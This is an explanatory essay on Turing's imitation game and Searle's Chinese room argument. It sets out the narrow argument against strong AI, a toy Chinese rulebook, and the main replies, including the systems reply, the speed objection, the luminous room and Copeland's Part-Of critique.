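# The Chinese room and the Turing test: whether passing a language test shows thinking or only symbol manipulation

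## The language test and the Chinese room

In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test as a way to decide whether a machine can think. A judge converses in writing with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart. The most famous argument against the test is the Chinese room, which the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but passes such a test in Chinese by following rules, and he concluded that a computer could likewise converse without understanding a word. By the mid-1990s, well over a hundred articles on the thought experiment had appeared, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, and philosophers still disagree about whether the argument is sound.

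### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, begins with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator sits in another. The interrogator knows the two players only as X and Y and must work out which is the man by questioning them. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. If asked about his hair, for example, he may reply that the longest strands are nine inches. The woman tries to help the interrogator. Her best policy is probably to tell the truth, but insisting that she is the woman won't help, since the man can type the same thing. The players answer by teleprinter so that the interrogator can't hear their voices. Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

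Taken literally, this means the machine pretends to be a woman, and a few scholars read Turing that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* favors the usual reading, on which the machine pretends to be a human being and competes against a person of either sex. The rest of Turing's paper fits that reading better. When he restates the question some pages later, he gives the human competitor's part to a man.

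Typed questions hide the players' voices and separate their intellectual abilities from their physical ones. Turing saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh, and he did not want to penalize it for failing to shine in beauty competitions. The questions can still cover almost any subject. His samples include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the witness declines), a chess problem, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness answers the sum after about thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred. Turing does not comment on the error, but it may well be deliberate, because he says elsewhere in the paper that a machine built for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

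Turing did not precisely define what counts as passing his test, and he fixed neither the length of the conversation nor the number of rounds. The figures that people often quote, a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes, come from his forecast for the end of the twentieth century. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some accounts treat these figures as the pass mark, while others require the machine to do better than chance at convincing the interrogator, or compare its success with the man's success in the original game. In 1952 Turing described another format, in which each member of a jury questions a single hidden player, and he worried that jurors would answer "machine" every time to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled. These differences matter little to the philosophical dispute, because Searle's imagined man passes however strict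 the standard is.

Turing wanted the game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he believed "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Answering it by studying how people use the words "machine" and "think" would, he wrote, amount to something like a Gallup poll. He asked instead whether there are imaginable digital computers that would do well in the game. He proposed that whatever does well deserves to count as thinking, but not that every thinking machine must do well, since a machine might think in a way very unlike a person and play badly. He did not offer the game as a definition of thinking. In a 1952 BBC broadcast, which *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes, he declined to give one and added that, if he had to, he could probably say only that thinking was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". He also conceded that opinions would differ about whether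 the new question was a fair substitute for the old one.

### Searle's counterexample

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that passing a language test is not enough to show understanding. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, and is not sure he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. People outside pass in more Chinese characters. He matches them by shape, follows the rules, and passes other characters back. Unknown to him, the characters coming in are questions and those going out are answers, and the answers are so good that nobody outside can tell them from a native speaker's. He is doing by hand what a computer does when it runs a program, and he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program does not understand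 Chinese either, at least not because of the program, since it has nothing that he lacks in the room.

Turing proposed the test, and Searle's Chinese room is an argument that something could pass it and understand nothing. Searle's story is full of symbol manipulation because he is attacking his opponents' view that thinking is symbol manipulation. He accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines that think. He even allows that an artefact might think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and treats this as an empirical question. He denies only that anything could think or understand *solely* by running the right program.

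Searle's conclusion does not by itself show that the Turing test fails. Turing believed both that a digital computer could pass and that whatever passes deserves credit for thought, and an objection to one belief may not affect the other. Suppose Searle is right that no computer understands anything by virtue of its program. The test might still be a good one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Turing test points out, if computers without understanding could never pass it. The Chinese room counts against the test only if a program really can produce the conversation, which Searle's story assumes, so this defence of the test would fail as soon as a computer passed.

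### The terms of the dispute

Searle argues against what he calls strong AI, the claim that running the right program is enough to have a mind and to understand. He does not object to weak AI, the claim that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Suppose a program answers questions about a story in which a customer storms out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger. A psychologist who uses the program to test a hypothesis about how people draw inferences needs only weak AI, but one who says that the program literally understood the story is asserting strong AI. A program could converse better than any human being and strong AI might still be false, because "strong" refers to the claim about minds and not to the program's ability.

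Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for combining them, and semantics is what the symbols mean. Searle gives the example of a computer that prints "4" when someone types "2 plus 2 equals?". He says it gets the syntax right but doesn't know that "4" means four. Formal symbol manipulation, which is all the operator does with his Chinese characters, depends only on the shape or form of the symbols. An example is a rule to write one squiggle whenever another squiggle comes in.

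Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief about hamburgers is about hamburgers. Despite its name, it has no special connection with doing things on purpose. Beliefs and desires have intentionality just as intentions do, while a general anxiety directed at nothing in particular lacks it. Searle holds that a computer's symbols have no intentionality of their own and are about something only to the people who write the program, type the input and read the output.

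The other terms name theories of what a mental state is. According to behaviourism, having a mental state is being able or disposed to behave in certain ways. On this view, believing it will rain is just tending to take an umbrella, bring in the washing and say "yes" when someone asks if it will rain. This is the philosophers' version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a theory about the meaning of mental terms. It is different from the psychologists' version, which involves research on rewards and learning in rats.

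Functionalism also takes inner states into account. It holds that a mental state's kind depends on its causal role among inputs, outputs and other inner states, not on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) calls its "internal constitution". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) suggests that anything that stores information for later use might count as a memory, just as anything that traps or kills mice might count as a mousetrap. Computationalism is the form of functionalism on which the relevant causal roles are computations. A computationalist would say that working out a restaurant bill in one's head is carrying out a certain procedure on inner representations of numbers, and that a silicon device carrying out the same procedure in the same way would be working out the bill too. If some such theory is true, there is no evident reason why a computer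 could not have a mind. Searle's argument, if it succeeds, therefore threatens a leading account of human minds as well as some claims about machines.

### Behaviour, understanding and consciousness

"Can machines think?" can mean at least three different questions: whether a machine behaves intelligently, whether it understands, and whether it is conscious, that is, has any experience at all. Much of the disagreement comes from people who answer one of these questions and believe they have answered another.

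Turing's game tests only behaviour. Searle assumes that the operator in the Chinese room gives answers as good as a native speaker's. He never predicted that computers would talk badly, so better conversation from them does not by itself count against his argument.

Searle means "understanding" in the everyday sense, in which he understands stories in English, understands French less well and German even less well, and does not understand Chinese. Critics told him that understanding comes in kinds and degrees. He agreed, but replied that he needed only clear cases. His car and his adding machine understand nothing, he said, and neither does the programmed computer. Others have used the word differently. Roger Schank, the Yale researcher whose story-answering programs Searle took as his example, explained in 1978 that by "understand" he meant that a program could build a linked causal chain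 representing what happened in a story. A program may well do that, and Searle's argument does not deny it, but this would not establish understanding in the everyday sense, which is what Searle's opponents want to show.

Searle's 1980 paper is mainly about understanding and intentionality, but by 2010 he was describing the argument as a demonstration that running a program is not enough "for consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the argument notes that the original version does not directly support this extension to consciousness. The link depends on Searle's further view that a state with genuine intentionality must be at least potentially conscious. People who reject that view can hold that a program might produce understanding without any experience, or that a robot might have the consciousness of a dog and no grasp of language. Turing also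 kept consciousness apart from his own question. He granted that consciousness was mysterious, but did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before deciding what to say about a machine that played the imitation game well.

### Two ways of answering Searle

Searle's critics do not all reject his conclusion for the same reason, and two of their reasons pull against each other.

Some hold that the right behaviour is enough for understanding. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that a system that appears able to understand Chinese would have to understand it, so Searle contradicts himself when he describes a machine that speaks Chinese without understanding it. Critics tend to underrate this position. People credit one another with understanding based on what they say and do, without examining one another's brains. If "real" understanding made no difference to anything a speaker could ever say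 or do, it would be hard to explain what the word "real" added. A more cautious version holds that passing the test is good evidence of understanding but does not guarantee it. A single imagined case of passing without understanding does not refute this version, because good evidence sometimes misleads.

Functionalists hold that whether a system has a mind depends on its inner organisation. Two machines might give identical replies, one by drawing inferences from what it has perceived and remembered, the other by looking up each reply in an enormous stored list. A behaviourist has to treat them alike, but a functionalist does not. Block notes in *Troubles with Functionalism* that, by functionalist standards, behaviourism ascribes mental properties to things that do not have them. The philosopher Georges Rey complains that Searle treats functionalism as if it shared behaviourism's indifference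 to inner workings. Rey instead describes a "modest mind", a system that perceives, reasons deductively and inductively, makes decisions based on its goals and its picture of the world, and handles Chinese by converting it to and from its own inner representations. He argues that explaining what such a system did would require the same mental vocabulary we use to explain an ordinary Chinese speaker.

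A functionalist can therefore consistently reject both the Turing test and Searle's conclusion. On this view, good answers do not prove understanding, because the wrong machinery might produce them, but a program that gave a system the right organisation would thereby give it understanding.

Searle had anticipated the move. He wrote that his point was that a human being could follow any formal principles and understand nothing, not that two machines can match in input and output while running on different formal principles. He therefore means the operator to count both against people who think behaviour guarantees understanding and against functionalists. He needs much less to refute the first group, only a case in which fluent answers come from something that does not understand. To refute functionalists, he must also show that the room contains the organisation they care about, and that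 nothing in the room, including the operator, understands Chinese as a result.

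## What happens in the room and what it is meant to prove

### Schank's story program

Searle devised the Chinese room as a reply to claims about real software. In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale were writing programs that answered questions about short stories. People can answer questions about details a story doesn't state, and Schank wanted his programs to do the same. Searle used one of these programs, the Script Applier Mechanism (SAM), as his example, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*.

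In Searle's first example, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. In the second, the man is very pleased with his hamburger and gives the waitress a large tip before he pays. If asked whether the man ate the hamburger, people will say "no" for the first story and "yes" for the second, although neither includes the answer. Schank's program could do the same. It filled the gaps in the story using a script, a stored outline of what people know about restaurants. All of this was built by hand. The program could produce only a sentence or two about restaurants, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that it could rarely have surprised its programmers.

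According to Searle, supporters of strong AI claim that such a program literally understands the story and that it explains how human beings understand stories. He added in a footnote that he was not attributing these claims to Schank, whose own position was unclear. In a 1978 paper, Schank credited a computer with understanding in the title but credited the program in the text. In his 1980 reply to Searle, he conceded that none of his programs truly understood anything yet, and by 2015 he was saying that no computer could "understand when you tell it something". Schank's position matters little to the argument, because Searle chose his work as the example he knew best and thought the same reasoning would apply to any program that simulates a human mental ability.

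### Inside the room

Searle tests a theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked on the theory's principles. So he imagines himself in the locked room, in the computer's place. The Chinese writing reaches him in three batches. The second comes with rules in English for matching it to the first. The third comes with more English rules, which he uses to match it to the other two and to hand back certain Chinese characters. Without his knowing it, the people outside call the first batch the script, the second the story and the third the questions. They call the characters he hands back the answers, and the English rules the program.

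Searle's paper contains no actual rules, but a very small rulebook is enough to show what the work is like. (Readers who know Chinese will have to pretend that they don't.) Suppose the first batch is a sheet with two lines on it:

> 焦 → 没吃
>
> 香 → 吃了

The second batch is a single line:

> 汉堡焦了,他走了

The third batch is a slip with four characters:

> 他吃了吗

These are the English rules:

1. Look for 吃 on the slip. If it isn't there, stop.
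2. Take the shape to the left of the first arrow on the sheet and look for it in the second batch. If it isn't there, try the shape to the left of the next arrow.
3. When you find a match, copy the shapes to the right of that arrow onto a blank piece of paper.
4. Push the paper under the door.

The second character on the slip is 吃, so the operator goes to rule 2. The first shape on the sheet, 焦, is the third character in the second batch, so he copies out 没吃 and pushes it under the door. A Chinese reader outside sees a story, "The hamburger was burnt, and he left", a question, "Did he eat it?", and a correct answer, "He didn't." If the story is 汉堡很香 ("The hamburger was delicious"), the same four rules produce 吃了, "He did." Anyone who has followed the steps has answered both of Searle's hamburger questions in Chinese, and could have done so without learning that they were about food.

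This rulebook fails easily. A story in which the hamburger was *not* burnt would also contain 焦, and the operator would hand back the wrong answer. If someone asked about the tip, he would hand back nothing. Searle supposes that the programmers become so good at writing rules, and he becomes so good at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. Such a program would have to be far larger and subtler than four rules and two arrows, but on Searle's view it would only give the operator more of the same kind of work.

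The people outside also hand Searle stories and questions in English, a detail retellings often leave out. He answers these as any English speaker would, and from outside, his English and Chinese answers are equally good. The English questions work like the control in an experiment, because the man, the room and the quality of the answers are the same in both languages, but he understands only the English.

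Searle also uses the English questions against the claim that the program explains human understanding. A supporter of strong AI might say that when Searle reads English he is still manipulating formal symbols, only more of them and without noticing. Searle finds this incredible and says nobody has given any reason to believe it, but he admits he has not shown it to be false. So even if the thought experiment succeeds completely, it shows only that running a program is not *enough* for understanding. Programs might still play some part in how people understand.

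Turing had already described a person who runs a program by hand. He called this a "paper machine", and in a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, he wrote that he had made one that played chess. The operator followed a list of simple steps in ordinary language and did not have to know how to play chess, or even that a string such as "N-QB7" stood for a move. During the Second World War, Turing had written similar instructions in English for the human "computers" who worked on German ciphers and who did not need to know what their calculations achieved.

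If the operator of the paper chess machine sits in a closed room and passes his moves under the door, a person watching the board may conclude that somebody inside plays chess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether the operator does know how to play, and whether he would know if he memorized the instructions. Chess suits Searle's argument less well than Chinese does. It is at least tempting to say that the paper machine really plays chess, because a move is legal whether or not the person who wrote it down knew what it was. It is harder to say that understanding a question in Chinese consists only of answering it correctly.

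### The narrow argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes the argument against strong AI roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for conversing fluently in Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. I could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The "I" is Searle, or anyone else who knows no Chinese. The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so a critic has to reject one of the premises or show that they concern different things.

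The first premise can cover "any system" because Searle's opponents held that the program matters and the material does not, so the same mind could run on very different hardware. Searle cites the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who had shown in detail how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. If a computer can be made from these, it is hard to see why a literate adult with a rulebook could not serve as one. The word "thereby" requires the understanding to come from running the program, so an operator who learned Chinese in evening classes would not support strong AI.

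Critics have nonetheless found gaps in the argument. Mark Sprevak denies that every system can run every program, so he questions whether a man in a room could run this one. Others point out that the first premise is about the system that runs the program, while the second is about the man, who may be only a part of that system. This objection, called the systems reply, is the most common answer to Searle and needs its own section.

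Searle's conclusion is narrower than its reputation suggests, since he counts brains as machines and wrote in his paper's abstract that "only a machine could think". He said Martians might have beliefs and desires even though their brains were made of different stuff. Whether they did would be an empirical question, like whether something with a chemistry different from chlorophyll's could carry out photosynthesis. He was also willing to say that a digital computer can think, if "digital computer" means anything we can correctly describe as running some program. Humans fit that description and they think, though in his view not because of the program.

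### What counts as understanding

Most of the remaining disputes concern the second premise, which some critics say is too vague to be true or false. They argue that in some cases no further fact settles whether to use the word "understand", so people have to decide. Searle replied, as he did to the point that understanding comes in degrees, that he needed only clear cases. He insisted that the programmed computer has no understanding at all, whereas his own shaky grasp of German is a borderline case.

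Searle thought people naturally talk as if machines understood things because tools are extensions of our own purposes. We say, for example, that an automatic door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell. If Schank's program understood stories only as the door understands its instructions, he said, the issue would not be worth discussing. He was arguing against people who meant more than that, such as the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written in 1963 that the cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as the human kind.

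Simon was still defending computers in 2002, in a paper with Stuart Eisenstadt that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. He granted that Searle had refuted "logical strong AI", the view that any program that passes the Turing test necessarily understands. He and Eisenstadt defended "empirical strong AI", the view that it is possible to program a computer that convincingly meets the ordinary criteria of understanding. They argued that nobody could settle the matter without a definition of "understand" that supplied a test, and that by such a test some existing programs did understand. On their account, if these programs understood, it was because they linked words to the things the words stood for, as detected by sensors. This concedes a good deal to Searle, since someone who accepts it can agree with him that a man who has only paper does not understand Chinese.

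The psychologist Steven Pinker is more dismissive. He says that Searle is "merely exploring facts about the English word *understand*", which people are reluctant to use outside certain stereotypical conditions, and that nothing of scientific importance depends on it. Pinker mentions a science fiction story in which aliens refuse to believe that humans can think once they learn that our heads are full of meat. The aliens' confidence is no evidence that they are right, and the same may be true of our confidence that machines cannot think.

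Pinker is right that how people use the word "understand" can't settle what goes on in a machine, but the difference between Searle's English and his Chinese doesn't seem to depend on how we use the word. He can laugh at an English story, retell it or object to it, but he can't do any of these with a Chinese one. Scientists who called both conditions "understanding" would still need another word to distinguish them.

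### Whether the example relies on intuition

Searle's 1980 article appeared with twenty-seven commentaries. In one, *The milk of human intentionality*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett called the Chinese room an "intuition pump", a story that leads people to a conclusion by provoking strong intuitions. Dennett liked intuition pumps and used them himself, but thought this one misleading. In another, Ned Block objected that the argument depends on intuitions that certain things do not think. Evidence sometimes overrides intuitions, and Block suggested that we might have to adjust our concept of understanding if some computers turned out to belong to the same natural kind as human beings.

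To critics who complained that he was relying on intuition, Searle replied that he was reporting a fact. He does not understand Chinese, and going into the room does not change that. This is a better answer than his critics sometimes allow, as a comparison with Gottfried Leibniz shows. In the early eighteenth century, Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged until a visitor could walk around in it as in a mill, and he observed that the visitor would find only parts pushing one another. The visitor has to judge from the look of the machinery whether anything in it perceives. Searle's operator does the machine's work himself and has only to say whether he understands Chinese, which people can usually report reliably. But his report covers only himself. To reach a conclusion about computers, Searle must add that a computer has nothing the operator lacks, and critics can challenge that step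 instead.

Dennett thought that Searle had also made the example seem simpler than it was. The two men argued about this in The New York Review of Books in June 1982. Searle had ridiculed the idea that a man together with "bits of paper" might understand Chinese, and Dennett and his co-editor, Douglas Hofstadter, had misquoted the phrase five times as "a few slips of paper". Dennett apologized but held that the real phrase was hardly better, since it also made the apparatus sound trivial. He asked readers to imagine a man together with the Library of Congress and its staff, because a program that could pass any Turing test would be many orders of magnitude grander than anything yet written. Searle answered that he had always meant a very large number of bits of paper, and that the number made no difference because nothing in a library of any size gives anyone a way to attach meanings to the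 symbols.

The two sides disagree about what a reader may infer from a small case. The hamburger rulebook above fits on half a page, and a reader can easily see that it contains no understanding. Nobody could survey a library of rules in the same way, so a reader's sense that it contains "just paper" deserves less trust. Dennett's point weakens the second premise itself much less, because a longer rulebook of the same sort still would not teach the operator Chinese.

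In 2001 Robert Damper objected to the thought experiment because a program able to pass the Turing test in Chinese was so far beyond existing technology "as to amount to science fiction". He doubted that anyone could learn much from such a fanciful case, since people could judge it only by common sense, and quantum mechanics has shown how badly common sense can fail. Fluent chatbots have since answered his objection about technology, but his doubt about common sense still stands.

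### Speed

An operator working by hand would be very slow. Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, argued that this matters because speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. A creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to fend for itself is not intelligent in any practical sense, however complex it is. How fast it must think depends on how fast its surroundings change. In a world where everything important happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing.

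Dennett imagines two machines running the same program, one of them made of beer cans and string and about a million times slower than the other. A reply that takes the fast machine one second takes the slow one more than eleven days. Only the fast machine could guide a body through the real world, and Dennett thinks we may call it "literally a mind" for that reason. He can therefore agree that the man in the room shows no intelligence but deny that this tells us anything about a fast computer.

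Strong AI, as Searle defines it, is the claim that running the right program is sufficient for a mind, whatever the speed. Dennett replies that the right program is not enough unless "right program" means one that can run fast enough to deal with events as they happen. This amendment is sensible, but anyone who accepts it gives up the first premise of the narrow argument as it stands, and with it the claim that Searle set out to refute.

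The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagreed with Dennett in 1989, concluding, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that even extreme slowness does not by itself rule out thinking or consciousness. The encyclopedia adds that Searle's main claim is about understanding, which is different from being quick-witted. If we met extraterrestrials who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages. Maudlin seems to be right. Someone who needs a week to work through a page of Latin may understand it perfectly well by the end, even if they are too slow to hold a conversation in the language.

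Searle, like Maudlin, says that speed is irrelevant, but this point can also be used against him. If slowness does not prevent understanding, then the room's slowness is no reason to think that it lacks understanding. Pinker suggests that Searle has slowed the computations so much that we no longer recognize them as understanding, because we are used to much faster understanding.

### The luminous room

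Pinker borrowed his comparison from *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), by Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers at the University of California, San Diego. They imagined an objection to James Clerk Maxwell's 1864 suggestion that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A man stands in a dark room and pumps a bar magnet up and down. On Maxwell's theory, this sends out electromagnetic waves, so the room should fill with light, but it stays pitch-black. The objector concludes that moving forces around could never produce light.

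We know that the objector is wrong, but the Churchlands point out that Maxwell would have had trouble convincing him. Maxwell could say that the magnet was moving too slowly, by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>. The objector would reply that frequency is irrelevant, since the room already contains everything that Maxwell's theory requires. Maxwell could then say, correctly, that the room *is* full of light, but of a kind that human eyes can't detect, because a magnet that goes up and down once a second produces very weak waves about 300,000 kilometers long. People in the 1860s would have laughed at this. Maxwell could only insist that the experiment proved nothing either way, and that people should keep investigating whether electromagnetic waves behave exactly as light does.

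The Churchlands think that supporters of AI should say the same to Searle. The room may look "semantically dark", but people know too little about what understanding is to rule out that symbol manipulation produces it. The Churchlands agree with Searle that the room understands nothing, and they had their own reasons to expect rule-based AI to fail, related to how unlike a brain it was. But they object to how he reached his conclusion, and mainly to his general principle that symbols and rules are never enough for meaning, which the Chinese room was supposed to support.

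In his own article in the same 1990 issue of Scientific American, Searle retold the story with baskets full of Chinese symbols. He called it a "simple and decisive refutation" that readers could try with any language they did not know. The luminous room makes "decisive" hard to defend, because the objector's experiment is just as simple and anyone with a magnet can try it.

Still, the two cases differ in a way that favors Searle. Maxwell's equations related the frequency of the waves to their other properties, and gave a reason to expect visible light at high frequencies and none at low ones. No comparable theory predicts that symbol manipulation becomes understanding when there is enough of it or when it is fast enough. Without one, the luminous room shows that Searle might be wrong but gives no reason to think he is.

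### Whether the operator could understand without knowing it

The philosopher Larry Hauser argues against the second premise. Searle writes that it seems "quite obvious" to him that he would not understand a word of the Chinese stories, and concludes from this that he would not. Hauser compares this to a mistake he finds in Descartes, who could clearly imagine existing without his body and inferred that he could exist without it. People who understand a language normally know that they do, but they may not always know, so the operator might understand Chinese without being aware of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this would be abnormal but not therefore impossible.

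In his reply to the 1980 commentaries, Searle conceded that his ignorance of Chinese was an empirical fact like any other, and that he might one day discover, contrary to his deepest beliefs, that he was a competent speaker of Mandarin. But to establish this, someone would at least have to show that he unconsciously knew the meanings of many Chinese expressions.

The operator shows no sign of understanding Chinese. Suppose the people outside pass in a note in Chinese warning that the building is on fire. The operator looks up the shapes, hands back a fluent note of thanks, and stays in his chair. If they ask him in English what the note said, he can't tell them. He also couldn't pick out a hamburger from a row of dishes if shown the Chinese word for it. Other people can observe these failures, so his own introspection isn't the only evidence that he doesn't understand.

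Hauser could reply that the man's understanding of Chinese is cut off from his English and from everything he does except push slips under the door. But then it is hard to say why the understanding should be *his*. He can't use or report it, and he need not share the beliefs expressed in the Chinese answers. A critic who thinks that running the program creates understanding would do better to look for it in something other than the man.

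## Whether the whole system could understand when the man does not

The systems reply holds that even if the operator doesn't understand Chinese, the system as a whole understands the stories. That system includes the operator, the rulebook, the stored Chinese characters and the scratch paper on which he keeps track of his work. His job resembles that of a computer's central processing unit, which carries out instructions one after another. Nobody expects a processor to understand anything by itself, so people who give this reply think Searle should have asked whether the system understands, not whether the operator does.

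The philosopher Margaret Boden added in 1988 that the comparison between operator and processor is misleading in one respect, because the operator is conscious and the processor is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of her view, Searle's story makes us look at the room from the position of the component that does the work, so it is no surprise that we fail to see the system as a whole.

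### Leibniz's mill and Dneprov's stadium

Long before computers, Leibniz imagined a thinking machine the size of a mill, in which a visitor would find only moving parts. He concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance and never to a compound or a machine. If he was right, nothing made of parts could think, including brains. Someone who walked between the neurons of an enormously enlarged brain would see cells releasing chemicals but nothing that looked like a thought. Searle believes that brains think, so he can't accept Leibniz's reasoning in this general form. He has to allow that a whole can understand even if nobody could find the understanding by inspecting its parts.

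*The Game* (Dneprov, 1961), a story by the Soviet physicist and science fiction writer Anatoly Mickevich under his pen name Dneprov, came much closer to the Chinese room. In it, a professor named Zarubin persuades all 1,400 delegates at a congress of young mathematicians to spend a Sunday in a Moscow stadium. Each delegate receives binary numbers from a neighbor, performs a simple operation on them and passes on the result. The narrator cuts each number down to its first four digits, so when he hears "one-one-one-zero-one-zero" he tells the girl in front of him "one-one-one-zero". He does this more than seventy times without knowing why.

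The next day Zarubin asks who speaks Portuguese, and everyone laughs, because nobody does. He then reads out a Portuguese sentence and the Russian translation that the delegates produced in the stadium. The translation reads that people achieve the greatest goals through small but continuous effort, but its last word is gibberish because someone left before the end. The delegates had acted as the parts of a Soviet computer called the Ural. The Georgians were its memory, the Ukrainians had the rules of grammar, and the Russians had the dictionary.

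Most of the audience take this as proof that machines can't think. One delegate, Golovin, objects that each of them had acted like a single neuron, and nobody ever said that a single neuron has thoughts. He says a thought is the joint product of many neurons. This is the systems reply, made nineteen years before Searle's paper. Golovin sits down after Zarubin answers that, in that case, the air over the stadium must have been full of "machine superthoughts" that nobody there could conceive of.

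He gave up too easily. He only had to claim that 1,400 people, organized in the right way, could jointly do something that none of them did alone, which doesn't require thoughts floating in the air. The philosopher David Cole later turned the example around by imagining that each of his own neurons was conscious and knew all about receiving neurotransmitters and releasing them to its neighbors. The neurons would find it incredible that together they understood English, even though they did.

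Even so, Zarubin may well be right about the stadium. The program only looked up words and applied rules of grammar, and anyone who understood the sentence would have noticed that its last word was nonsense. These are reasons to doubt that this particular program produces understanding, but the delegates' ignorance of Portuguese is not one.

### The man who memorizes the rulebook

Searle replies by imagining that the man memorizes the rules and the Chinese characters, does all the calculations in his head, and works outdoors instead of in the room. Nobody could really memorize a program that size, but Searle's argument only requires that it be possible in principle. The man now contains the whole system, and he still doesn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means. Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand Chinese either, because "there isn't anything in the system that isn't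 in him".

The Stanford Encyclopedia compares Searle's argument with a later one by Andy Clark and David Chalmers about Otto, a man with a failing memory who relies on a notebook. If Otto can still recall information after moving it from his head to a notebook, then a man who memorizes his notebooks should gain every ability that he and the notebooks had together. Searle's man memorizes everything and still doesn't understand Chinese, so it seems that the man and his papers together never understood it either.

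This is a strong answer to the simplest form of the systems reply. A critic could say that the man in the room was only a part of the system and that the whole understood Chinese. But no larger system remains once he works outdoors, so a critic who still believes that something understands Chinese has to look for it inside the man.

Searle expected some opponents to say that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese, and that these have little to do with each other. He answers that they are not even remotely alike. The English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants and that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". He adds that the Chinese subsystem is really just part of the English one, since the man shuffles the characters by following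 rules in English.

Searle is describing what the *man* knows about the characters. If someone asks in Chinese what a hamburger is, the answer, also in Chinese, is that it is a patty of chopped beef in a bun. The answer is "I have no idea" only when the question is in English. If we take the English answer as showing what the Chinese subsystem knows, we have already assumed that there is no one to ask but the man. Searle can fairly reply that the Chinese answer is just more squiggles, and that nothing in the man connects them with actual hamburgers. That would be a good objection, but it concerns what gives symbols their meaning, and it would apply whether or not the man had memorized the rules.

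Searle also accuses his critics of assuming what they need to prove. He says their only reason for believing in a subsystem that understands Chinese is that the man has the right inputs, outputs and program and can pass the Turing test, but the two sides disagree about whether these are enough for understanding. The charge is fair against critics who insist that the system *must* understand, but not against those who say only that it might.

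Searle's last objection to the systems reply is that it would put minds everywhere. At some level of description, he says, his stomach processes information and runs any number of programs. If having an input, an output and a program in between is enough for understanding, then stomachs, hearts and livers understand things. Searle rejects the answer that a stomach takes in food while the Chinese subsystem takes in information, because the Chinese is not information to the man either. It is information only to the people outside, and they could choose to treat the man's digestion in the same way. The computer scientist John McCarthy had in fact written in 1979 that even thermostats "can be said to have beliefs", and Searle thought that a theory with this result could not explain what distinguishes minds from everything else.

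Defenders of the systems reply need not accept the comparison with a stomach. They credit the system with understanding because it runs a program for conversing in Chinese, and a stomach does not run one. An observer could perhaps invent a code that turned digestion into sensible answers to questions about hamburgers, but he would have to know the answers first and revise the code for each new question. With the Chinese room, anyone who reads Chinese can ask something new and understand the reply without such a code. Searle's charge does show that defenders of the reply must explain *which* systems understand, and "any system that processes information" is too broad an answer.

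### Whether a part can do what the whole man cannot

Searle's argument depends on a step from "he does not understand" to "nothing in him understands". In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, the philosopher Jack Copeland examines this step and a simpler, earlier one from the original story, where Searle moves from a premise about the man to a conclusion about the system. Copeland compares the earlier step to arguing that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea because Bill, who cleans its offices, has never sold any. The conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow from the premise.

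Copeland objects only that Searle's argument is invalid. He does not claim that the system understands, and his objection does not depend on whether it does. He agrees with Searle that the systems reply begs the question, and he thinks that Schank's program understood nothing.

Copeland thinks Searle's argument is valid in the version where the man memorizes the rules, because that version supplies two missing premises. The first is that the system is part of the man. The second, which Copeland calls the Part-Of principle, is that if a person can't do something, no part of him can do it. Searle gives no reason for believing this principle, and Copeland thinks it is false. He imagines that AI researchers kidnap a man and imprint a program on a small area of his brain without harming his other abilities. The program proves theorems in tense logic, which deals with past and future. The kidnappers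 type in formulas, and the proofs appear on a screen. The man doesn't understand any of the symbols and can't prove the theorems himself, but a part of him can.

If Searle insisted that the man can now prove theorems because a part of him does, he would have to dismiss the man's sincere denial that he can. He would then also have to dismiss the operator's denial that he understands Chinese, and Searle's whole argument depends on believing that denial.

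He might instead give up the general principle and keep it for understanding alone. Perhaps calculation can go on in a part of a person, but only a whole person can understand. Boden holds something like this, saying that people, not their brains, understand English, just as it is people who see bean sprouts. Searle can't easily agree with her, because he has written that he finds nothing odd in saying that his brain understands English. Once he allows that a part of a person can understand, he needs some other reason to deny that the memorized system does.

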